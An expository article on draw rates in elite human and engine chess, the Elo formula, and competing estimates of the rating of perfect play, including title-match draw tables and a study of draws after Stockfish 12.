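# Draw rates in elite human and engine chess, and the estimated rating of perfect play

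## Ratings, draws and the unsolved value of chess

Strong chess players often draw with one another, and the stronger they are, the more they draw. Chess programs, which have been much stronger than any human for about two decades, draw even more often. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg counted the draws between equally rated opponents in two large databases of games played up to about 2020. Humans drew between 35% and 55% of these games and programs between 46% and 84%, with the highest shares at the highest ratings. Many people take this as a sign that play at the top is close to the best the rules allow. Whether they are right depends on what the result of a game without mistakes would be and on what a chess rating measures.

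### The result of a game without mistakes

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, and its drawing rules prevent endless games, so the starting position has a definite value: a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to find this value in principle. His method starts with positions where the game is over and works backwards. A position is won for the side to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Any remaining position is a draw. Repeating this process eventually gives the value of the starting position. Perfect play means never making a move that worsens the result a player can force.

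Nobody can calculate the value of chess by working backward to the starting position, because there are too many positions. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games, and a more recent estimate of the number of possible positions is 4.8 × 10^44. Checkers has roughly the square root of that number of positions, and Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues needed 16 years to prove, in 2007, that it is a draw.

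An endgame table is a database that gives the true result of every chess position with a given small number of pieces. Complete tables cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting both kings, while the game starts with 32. One seven-piece position is a win that takes 549 moves, ignoring the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No human could find that win, and no program plays it correctly without the table.

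Nearly all experts believe that the starting position is a draw. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in 1889 that every expert already conceded it, and later champions from Emanuel Lasker to Bobby Fischer agreed. François-André Philidor, the leading player of the eighteenth century, thought White's first move was enough to win, but few have shared his view. The statistics support Steinitz. White has an edge, scoring between 52% and 56% in most large collections of games, but decisive games (those that either side wins) become rarer as players improve. If White's edge were enough to win, one would expect White to win more often as play improved. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has also worked on chess programs, guesses that Black can probably waste one move early on and still draw with perfect play afterwards, but that a second wasted move should lose.

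None of this proves that chess is a draw. Nobody has ruled out even a forced win for Black. Shannon noticed that such a win would be impossible if players could pass. White could pass on the first move and, because the starting position is symmetrical, would then have the same forced win, but both sides can't have one. The argument fails for real chess because players can't pass, and in some positions every available move does harm. Hardly anyone takes a Black win seriously. A White win hundreds of moves deep is a little harder to dismiss, since a win that no present player can find would not show up in the results. The estimates of how far today's players are from perfection mostly assume that perfect play leads to a draw.

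### Engines and their evaluations

A chess-playing program is called an engine. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, describe its standard parts as a generator of legal moves, a search that looks ahead through possible replies, and an evaluation function that scores the positions where the search stops. Scores are conventionally given in pawns, so +1.00 means that White's advantage is worth about one pawn, and 0.00 means that the engine evaluates the position as equal. The score estimates the players' chances, whereas an endgame table gives the result under perfect play. Under perfect play, a position that an engine scores at +0.40 is either a draw or a win for one side.

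Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, has been at or near the top of the engine lists for years. It evaluates positions with a small neural network. Leela Chess Zero, its best-known rival, uses a much larger network and examines far fewer positions.

### From a score to a rating gap

The Elo rating, a number for playing strength, takes its name from Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised the system. FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted it in 1970. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, is

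E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point rating lead raises this to 0.64, a 200-point lead to 0.76, and a 400-point lead to 0.91, or odds of ten to one. After each game a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers and 10 for established players above 2400. A draw therefore leaves the ratings of equal players unchanged but lowers the rating of a player facing a much weaker opponent.

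One can also run the formula backwards and find the rating gap that matches an observed score:

D = −400 × log10(1/E − 1).

A player who draws half the games of a long match and loses the rest scores 25%. Then 1/0.25 − 1 = 3, the logarithm of 3 is 0.477, and D is about −191, so the player is 191 points weaker than the opponent. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of games. Acher and Jézéquel's error formula gives a standard error of about 40 points for a 25% score over 100 games. That formula treats every game as a win or a loss, but draws make scores less variable, so the true error in this example is nearer 23 points.

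A player's expected score, E, combines wins and draws, so two equal players would have the same ratings whether they drew every game or won half each. The chance of a win is E minus half the draw rate, which is the share of games that end without a winner. Berg estimated the draw rate by fitting a curve to about 2.1 million games by players rated 2000 or higher. The curve gives a draw rate of 58% for two players at 2800, and 35% when a player at 2800 has White against one at 2600. In the second pairing, the stronger player's expected score of 0.76 consists of roughly 58% wins, 35% draws and 6% losses.

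The formula's assumptions are harder to justify near perfect play. Berg shows that the formula follows if each player's performance varies from game to game around their rating, with the same spread for everyone and no upper limit. But performance in chess has an upper limit, and a perfect player's performance would not vary. The formula already fits real players imperfectly, and worst in mismatches. The weaker side scores somewhat better than predicted among humans and worse than predicted among engines. An estimate of the rating of perfect play that adds up several large gaps will accumulate these errors.

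The formula also doesn't account for who moves first. In the same human games, White's advantage was worth about 35 rating points. Serious tests cancel this advantage by having the players swap colours.

### Why a draw limits a rival's lead

If the starting position is a draw, a perfect player never loses with either colour. It therefore scores at least 50% against any opponent, and no opponent can earn a higher rating from their games. If White had a forced win instead, the perfect player would win every game with White and at worst lose every game with Black, so it would still score at least 50% over equal numbers of games with each colour. Its score against a fallible opponent would depend on how it chooses among moves that all preserve the result.

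A draw is worth half a point, however strong the opponent. A player who draws a share d of the games against a stronger rival therefore scores at least d/2, even after losing every other game, so the rival's rating lead can be at most 400 × log10(2/d − 1) points.

| Share of games drawn | Score if all the others are lost | Rival's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49% | 7 |
| 90% | 45% | 35 |
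| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 10% | 5% | 512 |
| 2% | 1% | 798 |

This arithmetic underlies much of the argument about a rating ceiling in chess. If today's best engine could draw half its games against a perfect player, the head-to-head score would put perfect play at most 191 points above it, no matter how much better the perfect player understood the game. The weak point is the assumed draw rate, because we can count an engine's draws against other engines but have to infer how often it would draw against a perfect player. A perfect player should be harder to hold than another engine, since it makes no mistakes and perhaps also sets harder problems.

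### Rating pools and the current numbers

Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating on a list would not change the results the formula predicts. The general level of a list is therefore a convention, and it has meaning only within one rating pool, the set of players whose games against one another fix the scale. Human players are rated in FIDE's pool. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen led it in December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. Carlsen's peak was 2882, in May 2014.

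Engines have their own rating pools, which groups of hobbyists run by playing thousands of automatic games. In February 2026, Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, rated Stockfish 18 at 3612, give or take 11 points, after 2,800 games of ordinary chess. In March, Schüle gave a rival engine, Reckless 0.9.0, the same rating. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* puts Stockfish 18 at 3804 in a pool of fast games. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports ratings from another group of testers of 3829 for Chess324, a variant that shuffles the pieces but leaves kings and rooks on their usual squares, and 4093 for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the whole back row. Stockfish 18 therefore has four ratings that span almost 500 points, even though it did not become stronger between lists.

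Even the gap between two engines changes from list to list. Stockfish 18 leads the engine Obsidian 16 by 63 points at Chess324 but by only about 17 on Schüle's list for ordinary chess. The lists use different time limits, hardware and starting positions, and positions that produce more draws narrow the rating gaps. Banks advises readers to compare several lists before they judge an engine's strength.

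For the same reason, "3600" on an engine list is not a FIDE rating. Engines do not play in FIDE events, and no regular stream of games connects the two scales. There is therefore little basis for subtracting Carlsen's 2804 from Stockfish's 3612 and using the formula to convert the 808-point difference into about one point for Carlsen in every 106 games. No one doubts that the engines are much stronger, but the size of their lead in FIDE points is uncertain, as is any ceiling calculated on an engine list and quoted as a human rating.

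The engines are also still improving. Stockfish 19 was released in September 2026, and its developers report a gain of up to 44 points over version 18, which corresponds to a score of about 56% against it. They tested the two versions in pairs of games, played from the same opening position with colours reversed, and version 19 won more than three times as many pairs as it lost. Version 18 was therefore making mistakes that a better program could exploit, at least from the positions in the test.

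### Draw rates, distance and what follows from it

Game records show how often the best players draw but not how far they are from perfect play, because beyond the endgame tables there is no perfect opponent to test them against. Two engines may draw because neither makes a serious mistake, or because each misses the wins that the other allows. Stockfish and Leela could plausibly share blind spots, because Stockfish's developers trained the new version on hundreds of billions of positions that they had scored with a Leela network. A high draw rate is therefore evidence of near-perfect play, but it needs checking against other measures.

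If perfect play were only 100 rating points above the best engine, we would know how much more a better player could score against that engine from the normal starting position and under normal scoring. We still wouldn't know how the same two players would fare if one of them began a knight down, or how much greater intelligence is worth in activities where no rule guarantees the weaker side a draw.

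## Why perfect play has no single rating

Perfect play rules out mistakes, but in a drawn position it seldom leaves only one move. White has 20 legal first moves, and if chess is a draw, most of them probably keep the draw. A hypothetical 32-piece endgame table would list both the popular 1.e4 and the rare 1.a3 as draws, with no reason to prefer either. A fallible opponent may still find one of them much harder to hold against, so two players who never make a mistake can score differently against the same opponent.

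### Kinds of perfect player

A value-preserving player chooses at random among the moves that keep the best available result. Against a strong engine, it would probably give up small advantages until its position was nearly lost. Few moves would then hold the draw, but it would always play one of them. It would never lose such a game, but it would rarely pose difficult problems for its opponent.

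A fast-finishing player also chooses at random in drawn positions, but wins as quickly as possible when winning and delays defeat as long as possible when losing. If chess is a draw, these two players behave identically until someone makes a mistake.

A Stockfish-guided player uses Stockfish to choose among the moves that preserve the theoretical result. It should keep pressing in drawn positions, because Stockfish rates some of these positions higher than others. Changing the engine or its settings would produce a different player of this kind.

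An opponent-aware player picks the moves that score best against its particular opponent. It will enter a theoretically lost position if it knows that the opponent will miss the refutation. That move is a theoretical mistake, but no other player can score more against that opponent.

The choice among equally sound moves matters in practice in the endgame of king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen normally wins. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne played two games of this endgame against BELLE, Ken Thompson's chess machine, which defended using a complete table. BELLE was a fast-finishing player, meaning that it held out as long as possible, and it apparently chose at random among equally long defences. Both games began from positions in which White needs 31 moves to win the rook or give mate. BELLE claimed a draw under the fifty-move rule in the first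 game, and Browne won the second on the fiftieth move.

In *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, Haworth (2003) asked whether BELLE could have made better use of its free choices. He models fallible players on a scale that runs from 0 for random play towards perfection, and places Browne above 17. In one position from the second game, BELLE had four equally long defences. One was best against opponents below 16, another between 16 and 35, and another above 35, while the fourth was never best. Choosing well throughout that game would have delayed Browne by about a quarter of a move on average, and a delay of one move would have meant a draw.

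That gain is small, but people do make larger errors when a program tries to induce them. Jansen (1992) argues in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* that a player can beat the theoretical value of a position only if the opponent makes a mistake, so it helps to steer towards positions where mistakes are likely. Jansen studied how people play the same endgame and wrote a program that combined the table with rules of thumb about what they find difficult. Human subjects made larger average errors against this program than against an ordinary table-based one. Deliberately inferior moves are harder to justify. Haworth examined a position where Jansen had suggested such a move and found that it helped only against opponents below about 2.7 on the scale, whose play is close to random.

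*Giraffe* (2015) explains that almost all engines assume a perfect opponent, to the limit of their own ability, because counting on mistakes is risky. Leela Chess Zero is a partial exception. Its "contempt" setting, described in Lc0 (2023), uses the estimated rating gap between the players to adjust the predicted chances of a win, draw or loss during the search. TechSpot reports that younger grandmasters similarly choose engines' second-ranked moves because human opponents find them hard to answer.

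Adapting to the opponent can also mean playing more cautiously. In Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board, *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) discusses a tactic that wins immediately at least half the time and otherwise leaves the player well behind in material. The tactic guarantees an expected score of 50% against anyone, so it is probably the best move against a perfect opponent, but a slow endgame probably wins more often against a much weaker one.

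### A worked example

Suppose that chess is a draw and that a perfect player meets a particular fallible opponent. Three sound lines all keep the draw but differ in how often the opponent goes wrong. An unsound trap wins if the opponent falls into it and loses otherwise. The percentages are invented.

| Choice | Wins | Draws | Losses | Expected score | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sound line | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
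| Livelier sound line | 10% | 90% | 0% | 55% | +35 |
| Sharpest sound line | 40% | 60% | 0% | 70% | +147 |
| Random choice among the three | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 58.3% | +58 |
| Unsound trap | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% | +241 |

The random chooser wins (0 + 10 + 40)/3 = 16.7% of its games and draws the rest. A player who always takes the sharpest sound line performs 89 rating points higher against this opponent, although neither of the two makes a mistake. The player who sets the trap scores higher than both by playing a move that loses by force.

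The real differences could be much larger. If an opponent always gives the same replies, a player who knows them may be able to win every game, and the formula then gives no finite rating lead.

### Ratings that do not add up

A perfect opponent refutes the trap every time. Judged by results against the fallible opponent, the player who always sets the trap (the trapper) is about 180 points stronger than the value-preserving player. The Elo formula therefore gives the trapper an expected score of 74% when the two meet, but it actually scores zero.

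Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition for Elo ratings to reproduce a set of results. If p_ij is the probability that player i beats player j (or the expected score, when draws are possible), then every three players must satisfy

log(p_ij / p_ji) + log(p_jk / p_kj) + log(p_ki / p_ik) = 0.

Each term is a head-to-head rating lead. If a single scale fit all three players, these leads would sum to zero around the triangle. In the example, the trapper leads the fallible player by 241 points, and the value-preserving player leads the fallible player by 58. On a single scale, the trapper would therefore lead the value-preserving player by 183 points, but the value-preserving player wins every game between them.

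The same players can also come close to a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A perfect player who always picks the quiet line beats the trapper, the trapper beats the fallible player, and the fallible player draws every game with the perfect player. The fallible player cannot outscore the perfect player, who never scores below 50%. A full cycle therefore requires replacing the perfect player with an engine that refutes the trap but loses slightly more often than it wins against the fallible player.

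Full cycles occur between real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues describe one among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used its value network beat a version that used its policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to these results gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

A truly opponent-aware player would not set the trap for a perfect opponent, but would play soundly and draw. That removes the cycle, but the rating leads still don't add up. The opponent-aware player is 241 points above the fallible player, yet level with a value-preserving player who is only 58 points above the fallible player. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) treats such cases separately from cycles. Results can be transitive, meaning that whoever beats the stronger of two players also beats the weaker,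 even when the rating leads don't add up. Both papers propose giving each player several numbers, which predict results better but are harder to read as a ranking.

A rating list will still assign each of these players one number, but that number will depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose one value-preserving player, one trapper and several copies of the fallible player all play one another equally often. With four copies, the value-preserving player is expected to score 3.33 points per round and the trapper 3.20. With five copies, the trapper leads by 4.00 to 3.92 and would also have the higher rating, even though every player plays the same way as before.

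Such conflicts may be less common between very strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that games like Go contain enormously long cycles, but these consist of weak strategies. They suggest that cycles become rarer as play gets stronger, and their measurements on nine games are consistent with this. If this holds for chess, a single scale should describe the results of leading engines against one another fairly well. That scale would not determine how many points each perfect player takes from weaker opponents, which is how the perfect players in the example differ.

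Perfect play has no single rating even in a game where programs can play perfectly. In Hex, a board game without draws, the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets MoHex's rating to zero and rates other programs relative to it. But another perfect program might win more games against the same opponents, and so rate higher, by choosing moves that are harder to answer when it starts from a lost position.

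### The Gerdes–Regan exchange

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who uses statistical models of chess moves to detect cheating, has estimated the rating of perfect play for years. He defended the estimate in *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a blog post about DeepMind's program AlphaZero, and a reader named Peter Gerdes objected in the comments that perfect play and ratings are incompatible. Gerdes wrote that a player who wants the highest rating should try to make imperfect opponents make mistakes. Against a known configuration of Stockfish, such a player could simulate all possible games and choose the ones it wins. Against an unknown opponent, it could maximise its chances over all the programs it might be facing. How much a player limited to perfect moves could do this would depend on how many such moves a typical position offers.

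Regan replied that the estimate rested on a postulate about an existing engine, not on a particular perfect player. The postulate was that a slightly randomised Stockfish 8, running on perhaps four processors, would score at least 10–15% against any strategy. Regan therefore called "God" a universal quantifier, meaning that the claim covers all possible players. A stronger program could disprove the postulate by scoring over 90% against the randomised Stockfish.

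This answers the point about definitions, because "any strategy" already includes the opponent-aware player. But Gerdes doubted that the postulate is true. If only one move preserved the result at every turn, an engine would have to find every such move to score at all, and Gerdes thought this unlikely when engines still choose different best moves. The objection is weaker if chess is a draw with many drawing moves, since two engines can then choose different moves that both keep the draw. Gerdes also allowed that Regan's figure might describe the best engine anyone could build, but expected a sudden jump for a player with unlimited computation. Matches between existing engines can't show whether that jump exists.

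### Top-class strategies

By 2025 Regan had turned the postulate into a definition. The University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025) define a strategy as a rule that assigns a move to every position, or a probability distribution over such rules. A strategy s is top-class if its expected score against every opposing strategy s′ is at least 0.25, the score from drawing half the games and losing the rest. Letting the opponent randomise doesn't change which strategies qualify, because a random mixture of strategies scores the average of its parts and so cannot do better than the best of them.

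Randomising s makes it harder to beat with prepared games. If an engine always gives the same reply in the same position, someone with a copy of it can search at home for one win with White and one with Black, then repeat those two games for ever. The engine scores zero against this opponent even if it draws with everyone else, so it is not top-class. If it instead chooses at random whenever two moves have the same evaluation, it will follow a prepared game with ten such choices only once in 2^10 = 1,024 attempts on average. Regan would not have the engine play a move that it evaluates as clearly worse, so randomising should weaken it only slightly.

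Randomisation protects against a memorised win, but an opponent who can run the copy during the game can work out a new plan after every toss. Randomisation therefore won't save an engine that can be led into trouble in most branches.

Regan thinks it possible, even plausible, that the best current engines are top-class on ordinary hardware, given a little randomisation and two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move. This is a stronger claim than the 2017 postulate, though it concerns stronger engines. A guaranteed score of 10–15% limits any opponent's head-to-head lead to between about 300 and 380 rating points, while 25% limits it to 191, which gives Regan a ceiling in the 3800s. Matches cannot prove that an engine is top-class, because they never cover every strategy, but a single opponent scoring more than 75% in the long run would disprove it.

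The limit also applies only to head-to-head games. An opponent-aware player might score 75% against Stockfish and nearly 100% against every other engine on a rating list. Its rating, fitted to all those games, could be more than 191 points above Stockfish's.

### What the estimates take perfection to mean

Estimates based on draw rates assume only that players never worsen the result. *God's Chess Rating* (doctorsplendiferous, 2021) extrapolates the rise in draw rate with rating to the point where every game is drawn. If chess is a draw, two value-preserving players draw all their games with each other, and so do two Stockfish-guided ones. The method therefore can't distinguish these two kinds of player, although their ratings in a pool of fallible engines could differ widely.

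Estimates from a guaranteed minimum score apply to every opponent, including one who knows the engine's program. So do arguments based on how often a player who moves at random would play a faultless game by luck, because if chess is a draw, a faultless game earns at least half a point against anyone.

Estimates based on search depth extrapolate the rating an engine gains from each extra ply, or move by one side. An engine whose search stops short of the end of the game can still score one drawn position above another. Once the search reaches the end of every line, all drawing moves have the same value and the engine has no basis for choosing between them. The extrapolation may therefore end at the value-preserving player, which presses fallible opponents less than the engines used for the estimate do.

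Estimates from average error use another standard, based on an engine's evaluations. *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), also by Regan, fits a line to players' ratings and their average loss of value per move, then finds the rating at which the loss is zero. A value-preserving player who let a position slip from +0.30 to −0.80 without changing the result would appear to have played badly. If the evaluations came from Stockfish, a player guided by Stockfish would appear to make almost no errors. Endgame tables avoid this problem, and *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses them to identify human mistakes exactly, but only in positions with at most six pieces.

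## Draws in world championship matches and elite tournaments

World championship matches are the longest record of games between the best players of each period. In the first official match, in 1886, Wilhelm Steinitz beat Johannes Zukertort with ten wins, five losses and five draws, so 75% of the games were decisive. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, played between 2013 and 2021, 13 of the 56 classical (slow) games were decisive, or 23%. *Lengthy Correspondence*, a 2022 column in The Spectator, compares these matches and attributes the change to skill rather than style, because modern players make far fewer mistakes.

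Match rules alone don't seem to explain the rise in draws. Steinitz and Zukertort played until one of them had won ten games, and draws didn't count. The matches of 1978, 1981 and 1984–85 had the same kind of rule, with a target of six wins, yet 71 of their 98 games were draws. The draw rate also rose in tournaments. In 5,598 games from international tournaments, W. F. Streeter found 14% draws in 1851–1878, 32% in 1881–1914 and 37% in 1919–1932. Rules may partly explain the 14% figure, since players at London in 1862 had to replay drawn games until someone won.

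### Title matches since 1972

The counts below cover classical games, not the faster tie-breaks. They also omit one game in 1972 and one in 2006 that a player forfeited by not appearing. Two rival titles existed between 1993 and 2006, and the list covers matches for the one held by Garry Kasparov and then Vladimir Kramnik.

| Match | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 Fischer–Spassky | 20 | 11 | 55% |
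| 1978 Karpov–Korchnoi | 32 | 21 | 66% |
| 1981 Karpov–Korchnoi | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| 1984–85 Karpov–Kasparov (abandoned) | 48 | 40 | 83% |
| 1985 Kasparov–Karpov | 24 | 16 | 67% |
| 1986 Kasparov–Karpov | 24 | 15 | 63% |
| 1987 Kasparov–Karpov | 24 | 16 | 67% |
| 1990 Kasparov–Karpov | 24 | 17 | 71% |
| 1993 Kasparov–Short | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 1995 Kasparov–Anand | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| 2000 Kramnik–Kasparov | 15 | 13 | 87% |
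| 2004 Kramnik–Leko | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| 2006 Kramnik–Topalov | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| 2008 Anand–Kramnik | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 2010 Anand–Topalov | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 2012 Anand–Gelfand | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| 2013 Carlsen–Anand | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 2014 Carlsen–Anand | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 2016 Carlsen–Karjakin | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| 2018 Carlsen–Caruana | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 2021 Carlsen–Nepomniachtchi | 11 | 7 | 64% |
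| 2023 Ding–Nepomniachtchi | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| 2024 Gukesh–Ding | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| 2026 Sindarov–Gukesh (after 12 of 14 games) | 12 | 8 | 67% |

In the latest match, between the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, and Javokhir Sindarov, eight of the first twelve games were drawn (67%). The draw rate was 80% after ten games, but Gukesh then won game 11 and Sindarov won game 12. Sindarov led 7–5 after the twelfth game on 8 December 2026 and needed one more draw to take the title, according to IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026).

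The draw rate rose a great deal between 1886 and 1972 but has hardly changed since. Players drew 68% of their games in the eight matches up to 1990, 70% in the next eight and 71% in the eight from 2013 on. Over the same half-century, engines went from curiosities to tools that every professional uses daily. These figures don't rule out a real increase in the draw rate. The difference between the first and last groups has a standard error of almost six percentage points, and without the abandoned match of 1984–85, the figure for the games up to 1990 falls to 64%.

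### Draw rates by rating

In larger collections of games, the draw rate clearly rises with playing strength. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) uses nearly four million classical games to estimate how often two players of the same rating draw, before and after the Covid interruption.

| Rating of both players | Draw rate, March 2015 to February 2020 | Draw rate, September 2021 to November 2023 |
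|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 27% | 29% |
| 1800 | 27% | 30% |
| 1900 | 29% | 33% |
| 2000 | 30% | 35% |
| 2100 | 32% | 38% |
| 2200 | 35% | 41% |
| 2300 | 40% | 45% |

Above that level, the draw rate climbs faster. *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a blog post about ten years of classical games between players rated 2500 or more, puts it at about 60% for two players rated 2600 and 67% for two rated 2750. In 2017 and 2018, players above 2750 drew more than 70% of their games. Berg's curve gives only 58% for two players rated 2800, probably because it is based mostly on games that are older or between weaker players.

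A rating gap reduces the draw rate more when the stronger player has White. According to the blog post, a 2600 player with White draws only 45% of games against a 2500 player, whereas a favourite with Black draws about as often as against an equal opponent, for gaps of up to 100 points. Ben-Moshe and Genesove's estimates for weaker players show the same pattern. At an average rating of 2300 and a gap of 200 points, before the pandemic, 26% of games were drawn when the stronger player had White and 32% when the weaker player did. When the weaker player has White, the first-move advantage narrows the effective gap. Another explanation, from the blog post, is that the weaker player will often aim for a draw and has a decent chance of getting one with White.

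### The rise in draws after 2020

The economists Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied how human results changed when a much better engine became available to everyone. In September 2020 Stockfish's developers released version 12, the first to evaluate positions with a neural network. It was about 130 points stronger than version 11 on engine rating scales, was free and ran on an ordinary laptop. Earlier engines already beat every human, but players still sometimes doubted the engines' judgement of closed or strategic positions. Ben-Moshe and Genesove think the new version removed nearly all of that doubt, so players preparing for a game could concentrate on understanding the engine's choice.

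The study started with about 55 million results from Chess-Results, a public tournament database. It kept classical games from individual events in which both players were on FIDE's list and had ratings of at least 1500, which left 3.92 million games. It compared the five years before the pandemic with the period from September 2021 to November 2023, leaving out the 18 months in between, when few tournaments took place.

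The overall draw rate rose from 23.6% to 27.7%. To allow for changes in the players' ratings, Ben-Moshe and Genesove fitted a smooth surface for each period giving the chance of a draw at every combination of average rating and rating difference. The later surface is 4.3 percentage points higher on average, while White's win rate fell by 1.7 points and Black's by 2.5. Before the pandemic, the draw rate at given ratings grew by only about 0.2 points a year, so the jump doesn't continue an older trend. It also didn't fade afterwards.

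A different mix of players could have produced the same rise, so Ben-Moshe and Genesove also looked at pairs who met in both periods with the same colours. These pairs played 87,309 games in the first period and 77,450 in the second, and their draw rate went from 29.7% to 34.4%. Changes in their ratings account for less than one point of the increase. A regression gives a similar answer:

Draw = α × Post + m(A, D) + error.

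Here Draw is 1 for a drawn game and 0 otherwise, Post is 1 in the later period, A is the average rating, D is the rating difference, and m is a smooth function estimated from the data. For the same-colour pairs, α is 0.040, with a standard error of about 0.002. The same two people, with the same colours and at the same ratings, drew about four more games per hundred in the later period.

It is much less certain that engines caused the increase. The database contains results but no moves, so it doesn't show who used an engine or which openings players chose. Ben-Moshe and Genesove argue against some other explanations. Rustiness after the lockdowns should have worn off, but in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 on, the draw rate was higher than in any month before the pandemic. They also found no change in FIDE's rules on draws that fits the timing. But the pandemic kept players at home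 and online for more than a year, which may have changed how they prepared or how readily they took a draw, and no comparison group went through the pandemic without the new engines.

The study also estimates how large an improvement in play would produce the extra draws. Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for the straight line that best converts a post-pandemic rating R into the pre-pandemic rating with the same chances of a draw, and found

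f(R) = 559.9 + 0.792R.

By this conversion, a player rated 2000 after the pandemic drew like a player rated 2144 before it. A rating of 1700 corresponds to 1906, and 2300 to 2382. The linear conversion removes about 94% of the squared difference between the two draw surfaces, so it describes the change well. However, the added points may not measure playing strength. If engines mainly taught people safe openings, draws would become more common without the rest of their play improving, and 144 points would overstate the gain in strength.

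Most of these players are far from the elite, and the fitted line covers only ratings from 1700 to 2300. Extrapolating it upwards brings the gain to zero at about 2690, which would fit the flat record of title matches. Leading professionals, who already prepared full-time, may also have had less to gain from a free engine than club players did.

### Why ratings barely moved

Despite this apparent improvement, the median rating in the sample fell 23 points, from 1951 to 1928, and players kept roughly the same places relative to one another.

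Ratings change only in response to scores, and a player's score stays the same when extra draws replace equal numbers of wins and losses. Suppose two players rated 2000 used to draw 30% of their games and win 35% each, but now draw 35% and win 32.5% each. Both still score 50%, so neither rating moves on average, even if both players now make fewer mistakes.

The new draws slightly lowered favourites' scores. At an average rating of 2000 and a gap of 200 points, the stronger player's expected score fell from 0.703 to 0.674, about as much as if the gap had shrunk by 30 points. Among pairs who met in both periods, the change was close to zero. In Go, where draws almost never happen, an improvement shared by everyone might not affect results at all, so researchers who wanted to measure such an improvement had to use an engine to judge the moves.

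For the same reason, we cannot tell from the top of the human list whether the best players are still improving. Carlsen's 2804 in 2026 is lower than Kasparov's 2851 in 1999, but that doesn't mean Carlsen chooses worse moves. Engine testers can check for improvement directly by playing an unchanged old version against the new one.

### Draws that come from incentives

A long run of draws can result from prearrangement or from hard-fought games. At the 1962 Candidates Tournament in Curaçao, which chose the challenger for the world title, Tigran Petrosian, Paul Keres and Efim Geller drew all twelve of their games with one another. The games lasted 19 moves on average, and there is good evidence that the three had arranged the results. Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana also drew all twelve classical games of their 2018 world championship match, but many of those were hard fights. Carlsen missed a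 win in the first game, which lasted 115 moves. In the sixth, an engine found a win for Caruana that hardly any human could have seen.

Even the 2018 match included a draw by choice. In the last classical game, Carlsen offered a draw on move 31 with the better position and more time on the clock. He was the favourite in the rapid tie-break that followed, and won it 3–0. Mikhail Tal agreed to a draw after 17 moves in the 21st game of the 1960 match because he needed only half a point for the title. In 1986 Kasparov wanted a quiet day after losing three games in a row, and Karpov, who had Black, was happy to draw. Draws like these are almost no evidence of how well the players would have held the position.

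The five matches between Karpov and Kasparov give a rough idea of how much circumstances can affect the draw rate. In 1984 Karpov took a 4–0 lead after nine games and needed two more wins. The next 17 games were draws, and officials stopped the match after five months with 40 draws in 48 games. In their four later matches, which had a fixed number of games, they drew 67% of the games, compared with 83% in 1984. The unlimited format can't be the whole reason, since the 1978 and 1981 matches also had it and their draw rates were 66% and 56%. The score probably mattered more, because Kasparov would have lost the match with two more losses and so had good reason to play for safety.

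Opening preparation makes it hard to tell accurate play from the wish to draw. In the 2000 match Kramnik answered Kasparov's king's-pawn opening with the Berlin Defence, a solid line that trades queens early. Thirteen of the 15 games were draws, and Kasparov won none. Gukesh used the same defence with Black in the third game of the 2026 match. In an interview published by Uzbekistan's national news agency (UZA, *Sindarov*, 2026), he said he had known everything up to Black's 15th move. Sindarov had to work out the replies at the board and had seven seconds left for the last move before the time control, but he held the draw in 60 moves. When both players know such a line, their opening moves may be excellent, but they are evidence of the strength of the engine used to prepare them.

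Organisers have tried to prevent early draw agreements by banning them before move 30 in 2016 and 2018, and before move 40 since 2021. Players can still draw by repeating the position. The first two games of the 2026 match presumably ended this way, since UZA reported draws on move 38 and after 20 moves. Players drew 22 of 24 games under the move-30 limit and 32 of 51 under the move-40 limit. The rule change may not have caused the lower draw rate, because the players and the length of the matches also changed.

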